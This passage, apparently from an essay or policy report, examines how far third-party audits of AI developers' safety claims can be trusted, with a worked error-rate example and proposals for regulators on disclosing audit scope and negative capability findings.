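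The hardest objection to answer is that an audit may reassure people too much. If 30 of every 100 safety statements are wrong and auditors catch 18 of them, 12 of the remaining 82 are still wrong. The audits have roughly halved the error rate, but anyone who treats a pass as proof will still be wrong about one time in seven. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing what the auditor did not examine and continuing unannounced checks on companies that have passed.

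Those measures help less when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because an audit that finds no such ability cannot establish that the model lacks it. The regulator should not issue a pass for such claims. It could instead publish what the auditor tried, how many hours the work took and which versions of the model the auditor could use, so that readers can judge how much evidence a negative result provides.
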